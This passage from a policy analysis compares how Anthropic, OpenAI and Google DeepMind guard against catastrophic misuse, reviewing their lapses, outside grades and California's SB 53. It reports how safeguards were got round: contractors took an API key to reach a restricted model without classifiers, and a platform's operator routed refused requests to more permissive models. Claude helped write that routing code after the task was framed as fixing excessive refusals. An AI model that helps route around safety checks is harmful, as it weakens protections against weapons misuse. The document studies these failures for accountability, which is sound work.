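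OpenAI has the most precise conditions, but they apply only when it formally adjusts its requirements. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models, and the safeguards on them, in every ordinary decision. The group could in principle accept weaker safeguards because a rival's were weak, without the public announcement that a formal adjustment requires. OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by promising to disclose the comparison whenever it affects the decision.

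Google DeepMind's basic standard includes marginal risk, meaning how much a release would increase the likelihood of harm. The company also applies this idea to the theft of model weights, and may accept weaker security if it matches the protection that others give to similar models. Two companies that both followed this rule could each use the other's weak security to justify their own, and neither would have a reason to improve first.

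### When a rival releases a model with few safeguards

Suppose a rival releases a model that can help novices make a known biological weapon, and that 100 people a year want this help. The rival's weak safeguards let 50 of them get it. A second company has an equally capable model whose safeguards would let 2% through. The attackers try the rival's model first, and those who fail then try the second company's. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that an attacker's chance of success with one model doesn't depend on what happened with the other.

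| What the second company does | People who get help while the rival's safeguards are weak | People who get help if the rival later improves its safeguards to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Does not release its model | 50 | 2 |
| Releases it with safeguards that 2% get past | 51 | About 4 |
| Releases it with safeguards that 20% get past | 60 | About 22 |

If the second company were Anthropic, it would have to keep its ASL-3 protections, because it has promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. But it could still use the rival's model to help justify a release, by pointing out in its Risk Report that the new model would add only one person to the rival's 50. If Anthropic thought the industry-wide risk was high and this comparison played a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust would have to approve. The promises in Appendix A to delay would probably not apply, since Anthropic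 would not have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be careful.

OpenAI could consider loosening its safeguards once it had confirmed the facts about the rival. At 20%, they would still be much stricter than the rival's at 50%, so OpenAI would keep its promise to have stricter safeguards than the rival. But nine more people would get help than with the original safeguards, and OpenAI would have to argue that this didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. For biological weapons, that would be very hard to defend. The condition about overall risk is therefore much more important than the promise about the rival.

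Google DeepMind would need a safety case if its model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for weapons. In the safety case, the company could cite the rival's model as a reason the release added little risk. Its governance function might reject the looser safeguards for the same reason OpenAI should, but it would not have to announce that it had considered them or show that Google's safeguards were stricter than the rival's.

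A company should treat any loosening as temporary because, as the last column of the table shows, once the rival has improved its safeguards, the company that loosened its own becomes the main source of help. Google DeepMind may revise its assessments after release, and OpenAI could tighten its requirements again, but neither clause sets a deadline. A simple fix would be to make any adjustment expire after a few months unless the company could show that the rival's model was still just as easy to misuse.

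### How automated research raises the standard for misuse

Some of Anthropic's most demanding recommendations on misuse apply to models that can automate AI research. Anthropic reasons that such models could speed up progress so much that dangerous abilities in other fields, including weapons, would arrive very quickly.

A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the normal rate of progress, meaning two years of progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to having 81 times as much. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that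 progress will keep accelerating.

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. Its simpler February 2026 test was whether a model could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the July version, Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed without AI.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. For this level, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even users backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer have security of roughly SL4 and strict controls on its own staff.

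Anthropic promises less than this for itself. Besides its research on unconventional security, it plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for threats, and test its models' behaviour systematically. To address misuse, it also plans to become better at finding jailbreaks than the people in its bug bounty programmes, which its automated system appears to have achieved in October.

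Crossing the threshold also affects who checks Anthropic's work. The company must get an external review whenever a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets these conditions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

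It isn't clear how the November statement affects this rule. The rule requires a review only when a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its statement partly on models it had not yet built, so it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable. It would be better to apply the rule to the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, because the point of counting expected progress is to prepare early.

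The reviewers must have relevant experience and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They see almost all of the report, may publish their disagreements, and judge whether Anthropic's redactions are justified. But Anthropic has up to a week after giving the report to the board and the Trust to send it to the reviewers, who then have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. The reviewers can embarrass the company if its reasoning is poor, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

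### Whether companies can judge their own arguments

Mowshowitz objects that companies judge their own arguments for safety, and he worries that a company in a hurry will find reasons to make exceptions. This concern applies to every document described above, because someone who wants to release a model can usually find another reason to do so.

Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold weeks before deciding that Mythos 5 fell short of the new wording. The revision made the threshold harder to reach by raising the amount of help a model must give, but easier to reach by lowering the required harm from weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 to events comparable to it. These changes may well have improved the threshold, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic made them for good reasons or convenient ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed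 the revision, and they also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board had to approve the new wording after consulting the Trust, which gives some protection, but no outsider had to approve it.

Anthropic also shows the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report possible breaches anonymously. About once a year, it pays an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the required people signed a report without considering whether they should have signed it.

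Anthropic defends its flexible approach by saying that specific lists of safeguards for future models are too rigid. This is a good argument against fixed lists, since a company that promised in 2023 to use a particular jailbreak filter might now be maintaining an obsolete one. But it doesn't justify letting the company judge its own safeguards, because an outsider can assess a flexible argument too. Anthropic's better defence is that no well-established organisation yet does this kind of review, which is a reason to start soon with a few experimental reviews.

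The GovAI researcher who reviewed Google DeepMind's framework objected more narrowly that the company doesn't name who can block a release. Google DeepMind says only that it has a well-established structure with clearly defined responsibilities. Neither the need for flexibility nor competition explains this omission. The company could name the committee or job title without limiting what the decision-makers may consider, and outsiders would then at least know whom to ask when something went wrong.

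The claim that a lone pause may not lower total risk is harder to assess. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, around the time it delayed Astra. Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company can stop some work for a short time, but not how much a pause of many months would set it back or whether rivals would use the time to catch up.

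OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's view that companies need to act together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers and government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI later proposed that all developers stop at agreed capability limits until they could show that their safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind its rivals, and that common rules would let each company know what the others had to do.

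This proposal addresses the right problem, but OpenAI has not specified the first limit or how a company would pass the check. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, which would probably do more to contain misaligned models than to prevent misuse by users. A shared rule on misuse could start more simply, with an agreement that no company will release a model that has crossed a weapons threshold until the same outside testers have tried to break its safeguards and published a summary of the results. This would cause some delay, but it would be the same for all the companies.

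## Where practice has departed from the commitments

Outsiders can rarely watch a company apply its framework, so some of the most serious known lapses are public only because the company reported them. Critics found others by comparing a company's documents with its releases. In some cases, the company broke a clear promise. In others, it published its evidence late, or the promise was vague enough for both the company and its critics to claim they were right.

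### Contractor traffic without classifiers

Contractors hired through outside vendors talk to Claude and judge its answers to help Anthropic train its models. From May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating prepared answers.

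The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and, as ai.rud.is pointed out, the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Staff who reviewed flagged traffic therefore received no warning from these platforms for eleven months.

Anthropic's safeguards allow exceptions for trusted users, but only the vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledges that the checks at many vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It also thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Red teaming would have been good cover, since the work involves asking for dangerous help.

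Anthropic had the classifiers and had promised to use them, but it didn't check that they were running everywhere. It already sends test prompts through its cloud partners' services. If it had also sent them through the contractor platforms, it would probably have found the gap within a day.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biology in what people had written on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

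That is reassuring about the 62, but it is weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker would have been hardest to spot. If staff drew their 30 from the 378 flagged ones and found nothing wrong, up to about 34 of the rest could still be concerning, at a 95% confidence level. Anthropic could have settled the question by reading all 378.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects serious help with a weapon to require repeated contact over weeks. But the 50,000 people averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, 133 million in total, so a contractor could have spread a long project over many short conversations. A better argument is that an attacker would have had to learn about the gap or find it by chance, and no evidence has emerged that one did.

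Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the rating should have been low rather than very low, because the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The public learned of the mistake in August, four months after Anthropic had closed the gap.

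Anthropic concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. The August report gives some support for this. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data had also been set up wrongly, and nobody had noticed for several generations of models. Mowshowitz wrote that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance they had found a route with no classifiers rather than a jailbreak. Testers have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, but this shows only how well the classifiers work where they are running, not how much traffic they cover.

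### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a second failure on the contractor platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that for about two weeks these models included the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, without classifiers to block dangerous biology.

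Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It said that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that the contractors had worked on a biological weapon, and worried more about distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. The route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic closed it, which is another reason to apply the same account security to contractors as to scientists with trusted access.

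### Anthropic's first list of missed requirements

Anthropic had started reporting its own lapses much earlier. In October 2024, after a year under its original policy, it listed four cases in which it had not fully met the requirements.

| Requirement | What happened | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | It finished the latest tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
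| Use the autonomy tasks named in the policy or, on one reading, change the policy first | It replaced them with tests it considered better | Clarified the policy |
| Draw out a model's full ability during tests | Some tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers | Began tracking these omissions |
| Leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in the scale of a model | It had not designed its tests in one subject to establish this margin | Noted in the new policy that it couldn't yet predict such margins with confidence |

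Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three-day delay, but the weak testing techniques were more serious. Weak testing can lead a company to underestimate a model's capabilities, and it may then never apply the safeguards it promised. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded in part by changing the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite, defends this kind of change, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is right when a rule turns out to be impractical. But a company that relaxes each rule it breaks will always seem to be complying, so it should also explain why it could not have met the old rule with more effort.

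### Disputes over what the wording requires

OpenAI faced a complaint of this kind in February 2026, after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as reaching its High threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI did not have these safeguards in place and had therefore broken both its framework and a California law.

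OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the framework attaches the requirement to the cyber threshold alone. OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the rule's purpose, since a model that soon loses track of a task is less likely to defeat the systems that confine it. But OpenAI could have clarified the rule before a model reached the threshold. It has not updated the framework since April 2025, so the same dispute could arise again.

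A similar problem arose when Anthropic narrowed its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Because Anthropic had changed the policy first, it followed the policy as written, and someone checking only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

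Outside reviewers have also questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In August, the company said that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

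### Google's late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on its significant new models. The company said that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments.

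For three weeks, people could use Google's experimental model without being able to read the company's evidence that it was safe. This was a failure of disclosure, and it does not show that Google skipped the tests or released a dangerous model. The label "experimental" is a poor reason for the delay, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Google could publish at least a short summary of its dangerous-capability tests on the day of any public release.

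### Biological misuse found in real use

Companies also learn how well their safeguards work from the cases they detect. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases of biological research that could contribute to weapons. The company says the people involved were working scientists and doesn't allege that they intended harm.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
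|---|---|
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with the work planned at a military institute | Classifiers blocked every exchange Anthropic found about the application |
| Plans for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers kept the researcher to Anthropic's weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| A grant application about how viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
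| A system for designing molecules based on venoms, for use as painkillers and other medicines | Largely allowed |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed |

Anthropic allowed most of the work on toxins and venoms by design, because its classifiers are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. It also allowed the smallpox-related application, which aimed to weaken a virus. All five cases involved trained researchers, and four had links to a state or its military. Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds covers help that only lets such experts work faster.

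The chikungunya case also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. The researchers used a platform that gave scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then built a system that used more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator described the problem as excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit the results of the chikungunya research.

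Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept access. Regional rules are easier to enforce than a judgement about someone's intentions, but they are a poor substitute for one. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology help only to vetted users, and that it needs to keep some data to detect misuse.

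Both conclusions are reasonable, but they also support measures Anthropic was already adopting. The company chose the cases and withheld the names of the institutions, so outsiders can't check its account. The five cases are poor evidence of how common such work is. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

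### Hacking and other misuse

Of the seven kinds of misuse in the September report, only biology falls under the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's framework. The report has 37 pages on cyberattacks and 10 on biology. In one cyberattack case, a suspected Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware when they had. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

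These attacks did serious damage but probably fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They support the view that cyber misuse will grow through many smaller attacks before any single catastrophe. They also show the danger of stolen access, since one criminal used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

OpenAI and Google publish their own reports on people who misuse their models, mainly for hacking, fraud and propaganda. But Anthropic said in September that it knew of no other private company that had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. Other companies may have found less evidence, looked for it less or published less of what they found.

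### Why disclosure can make a company look worse

Anthropic's record looks worse than its rivals' partly because Anthropic has disclosed more of its mistakes. A company that finds and publishes more of its lapses will appear to have more problems than a rival with just as many. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of Anthropic's Risk Reports but changed his mind because the company revealed embarrassing failures it could have kept secret. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

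Anthropic still withholds some of the information outsiders would need to judge it. Its August report lists ten measures that protect model weights, but ai.rud.is found that Anthropic had removed caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of weak points would help someone trying to steal the weights.

Outside reviewers can see more, but they have not always been free to publish what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing. For METR's November review of automated research, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings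 depended on the missing material. Neither review covered the weapons section, where Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap.

Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Each company could make its checks easier to verify by publishing the share of its traffic that passes through the required classifiers, including traffic from employees, contractors and cloud partners, and having an outsider test the figure. Companies that had never looked for such gaps would have to start, and a company that reported a small gap would no longer look worse than a rival that reported nothing.

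## How outsiders compare and grade the frameworks

Outsiders who grade the frameworks usually rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. But they measure different things, and none of the main assessments gives a company a single grade for how well it guards against catastrophic misuse.

### METR's survey

METR, which reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, describes the frameworks without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies and lists what their frameworks share, including tests for severe risks, security for model weights, safeguards on use and ways of holding the company to account.

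The written frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include these elements, but some commit them to very little. In the first edition, published in August 2024, METR reported that companies intended to "explore" accountability mechanisms such as oversight by boards or third parties. A reader who only counted the elements would give that the same credit as a firm promise.

METR has reasons not to grade the frameworks. It introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and it writes example frameworks and offers to help companies with their own. Its archive, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Anyone can use it to check what Anthropic changed and see how quickly a grade goes out of date.

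### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey that all three companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

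| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

The framework grade makes up only a sixth of the overall score. If Google DeepMind had earned an A for frameworks instead of a C, its overall score would have risen from 2.01 to about 2.34, roughly a C+.

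No row in the table covers only misuse. Risk assessment comes closest, because it includes tests of dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and rewards for finding weaknesses, but it also includes tests for misaligned behaviour. The grade for current harms depends partly on privacy, watermarks and military contracts. The Future of Life Institute did not grade the protection of model weights, because companies disclose too little about it.

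The experts considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and risk tiers. They also credited Google DeepMind for tying its security to RAND's levels. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for not making clear who has the authority to stop a release. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

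### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores only what companies promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 criteria to twelve companies. The criteria come from a proposal that adapts risk management from fields such as aviation and nuclear power for use in AI. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

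Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked that the companies had been treated consistently. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention a subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment that says "we will" earns more than one that says "we may". SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted system cards and research papers. The researchers dropped these because counting them favoured companies that publish a lot, and because a company that did something once has not promised to do it again.

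| What SaferAI scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Outside checks on those safeguards | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Standard the safeguards must meet, in words | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Standard the safeguards must meet, in numbers | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Security measures for model weights | 40% | 40% | 25% |

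The three companies tie on misuse safeguards because they got the same marks on both criteria. Each got 50% for describing its safeguards, which counts for 60% of the score, and 25% for evidence that the safeguards would be good enough, which counts for the other 40%. The weighted total is 40%.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 51% overall by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion. On misuse safeguards, no other company did better than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the best practice is already theirs. They could still learn something about protecting model weights from Amazon, which scored 74% for measures it described in detail, down to the encryption standards.

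Misuse safeguards make up only about 4.4% of a company's total score (35% of half of a quarter), so they have little to do with Google DeepMind's low total. The company fell behind mainly on governance, where it scored 11%, against 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils to review its decisions, but version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered the company's score for that change, although its summary of the company's strengths still praises the three councils.

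These scores are also out of date for two companies. SaferAI graded version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which Anthropic has since revised five times. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher's review, calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, partly because it sets out the company's risk process in five clear steps. But Google DeepMind still promises to involve outsiders only "as needed", so its 0% for outside checks might not rise by much. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute.

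### How one company gets its score

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has described, for each capability threshold, the standard its safeguards must meet once a model crosses it. The company can describe the standard in words, but it should be one that safeguards either meet or fail.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 rule, attackers with realistic resources must be "highly unlikely" to get consistent, dangerous help. The researchers accepted this as a standard for the lower weapons threshold, but noted that Anthropic had not explained which attackers count as realistic, had set no such standard for models that automate AI research, and had not yet defined one for ASL-4. A structured approach with important gaps earns 50% on SaferAI's scale.

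OpenAI got 75% on the same criterion. The researchers were impressed that it treated robustness, monitoring and trust-based access as three separate aims.

Zach Stein-Perlman read the same passage of OpenAI's framework very differently. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he accepted the three aims as directions but objected that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that it has achieved them. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but he thought this rule would suit any danger and therefore gives the reader almost no information.

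On his reading, Anthropic should have the higher score. "Highly unlikely" is vague, but it describes a level of protection, whereas OpenAI describes kinds of protection without a level. Someone interested only in misuse could also ignore Anthropic's missing standard for automated research, which would leave it with fewer gaps. Scores of 75% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI would be easy to defend and seem to fit the criterion better.

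The swap would hardly affect the totals. This criterion is worth about 0.85% of the total, so moving a company up or down by 25 points changes its total by about 0.2 points. But Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point, so it is safer to treat the two companies as tied. The lead would have disappeared if OpenAI had scored 25 points higher on five criteria of this weight. The main text and appendix also give different totals for Anthropic, 34% and 35%.

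### Where the graders agree and disagree

The graders agree that the thresholds are too vague, that company leaders keep too much discretion, and that independent oversight is weak. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied some of the evidence, although the institute's own experts decided the grades. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an academic paper that compares the frameworks with risk management standards, also overlaps with SaferAI's work. One of its co-authors, Siméon Campos, worked on SaferAI's study and led the proposal behind the study's criteria.

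The graders disagree most when a company's promises are stronger or weaker than its conduct. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more explicitly to working out how an attack might happen and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies on phrases like "if deemed necessary". Other graders also count safety research and model cards.

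OpenAI's first framework included a plan to look for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk, which the company dropped in 2025. SaferAI's researchers say OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept the plan. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because he thought the plan had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. He took a similar view of OpenAI's old promise to have independent auditors check its test results. The new wording is weaker, since OpenAI now brings in outsiders only when it thinks a release warrants it, but he considered it more honest.

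SaferAI's approach makes it easy to see when a company weakens a promise, but its researchers acknowledge that a company can score well for a promise it never keeps. They also check whether a process exists, not whether it works well, which explains another disagreement. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having a committee that advises its leaders on risk, while the institute's experts saw that the leaders could overrule that committee.

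The graders also disagree about the clauses that let companies consider their rivals' safeguards. SaferAI took marks off for these clauses, and the institute's experts worried about a race to the bottom. Stein-Perlman liked OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival and show evidence of it, but doubted the company would keep its word.

A different weakness of grades based on conduct is that graders see only what becomes public. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before Anthropic revealed the gap in its classifiers on contractor traffic. Anthropic had the best grade for current harms when the public did not yet know about one of its worst known lapses.

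Openness can also raise or lower a company's grades. A company earns credit for sharing information, and even for answering the institute's survey, but a serious incident it reports can count against it in other parts of the assessment. Graders could reduce this problem by penalizing a lapse less if the company finds and reports it than if a journalist or outside researcher uncovers it.

### The dispute over numerical risk limits

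Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute want companies to use more numbers. SaferAI would ideally have each company state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, in terms of both how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. Its example is less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in economic damage. SaferAI also wants any company that accepts more risk than is normal in aviation or nuclear power to explain why, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis.

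None of the twelve companies has set such a limit or given such an explanation. OpenAI scored 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 4% for defining their risk tolerance and explaining how they arrived at it. OpenAI has half of a limit, because it puts numbers on severe harm but not on the probability of that harm it would accept.

Stelling and colleagues want an explicit limit on acceptable risk for two reasons. Without one, a company in effect decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't examine that decision. A stated limit also makes it obvious when the company later accepts more risk.

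The main reply is that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophic misuse well enough to tell whether a company has met its limit. The researchers partly agree, suggesting that companies score badly on governance because they haven't adopted existing methods, but may score badly on risk analysis because the methods still have to be invented. Even a company that copied the best practice on every risk analysis criterion would score only 28%.

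Past experience is much less useful for estimating the risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe than for estimating the risk of an airline accident. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so they can measure very small accident rates directly. Showing from experience alone that the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is below 1% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 300 years without one.

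Nuclear meltdowns are also rare, so engineers estimate the risk by working out which combinations of failures would cause one and how often each part fails. A company could try the same with misuse, but it would have to guess most of the inputs, as in this invented example.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 1 | 100 |
| Chance that each gets past the safeguards | 0.1% | 5% |
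| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected successful attacks in a year | 1 in a million | 1 in 4 |

With a range this wide, a company with a limit of 1% a year couldn't tell whether it was ten thousand times below the limit or 25 times above it. It could also choose whichever guesses put it below the limit.

But a company can show that it is below a limit without a precise estimate, as long as it can show that the highest plausible figure is below the limit. If testing established that at most 0.1% of attackers would get past the safeguards, the high guess in the last row would fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 200, or 0.5%, even if the other two guesses were as uncertain as before.

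Establishing the 0.1% would be the hard part because safeguards, unlike pumps, face attackers who keep looking for ways to make them fail. A jailbreak that works for one attacker may work for all of them. A company would have to keep testing against new attacks and assume that its safeguards would sometimes fail completely for a few days.

For now, numerical targets for how well the safeguards work are therefore more realistic than a limit on the chance of catastrophe. SaferAI gives the example that jailbreaks should succeed less than 1% of the time. No company scored above 10% for setting such a target. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish jailbreak test results, so they could also announce a pass mark before testing.

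Anthropic argues that the right pass mark depends on monitoring and repairs. That is a fair objection to a single refusal rate, but a limit can also cover detection and repair. Anthropic could turn its 2025 estimate of how often a public universal jailbreak would be available into a limit, publish how often it exceeds that limit, and state in advance how it would respond if it did.

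## What the law now requires

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework in the United States risked little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that doesn't follow the framework it publishes. The European Union's AI Act already applies, and New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require companies to explain their promises and keep them, but none sets a limit on how much risk a model may pose.

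### From promise to duty in California

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, and set up an expert group to advise on a replacement. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the narrower bill that resulted, SB 53, as "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds on the frameworks that companies already had. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of unreleased model weights. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version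 and a justification within 30 days.

The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be hard to defend. The law makes an exception only when outsiders are given a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it, which would rarely be true of a public release.

### What counts as a catastrophe

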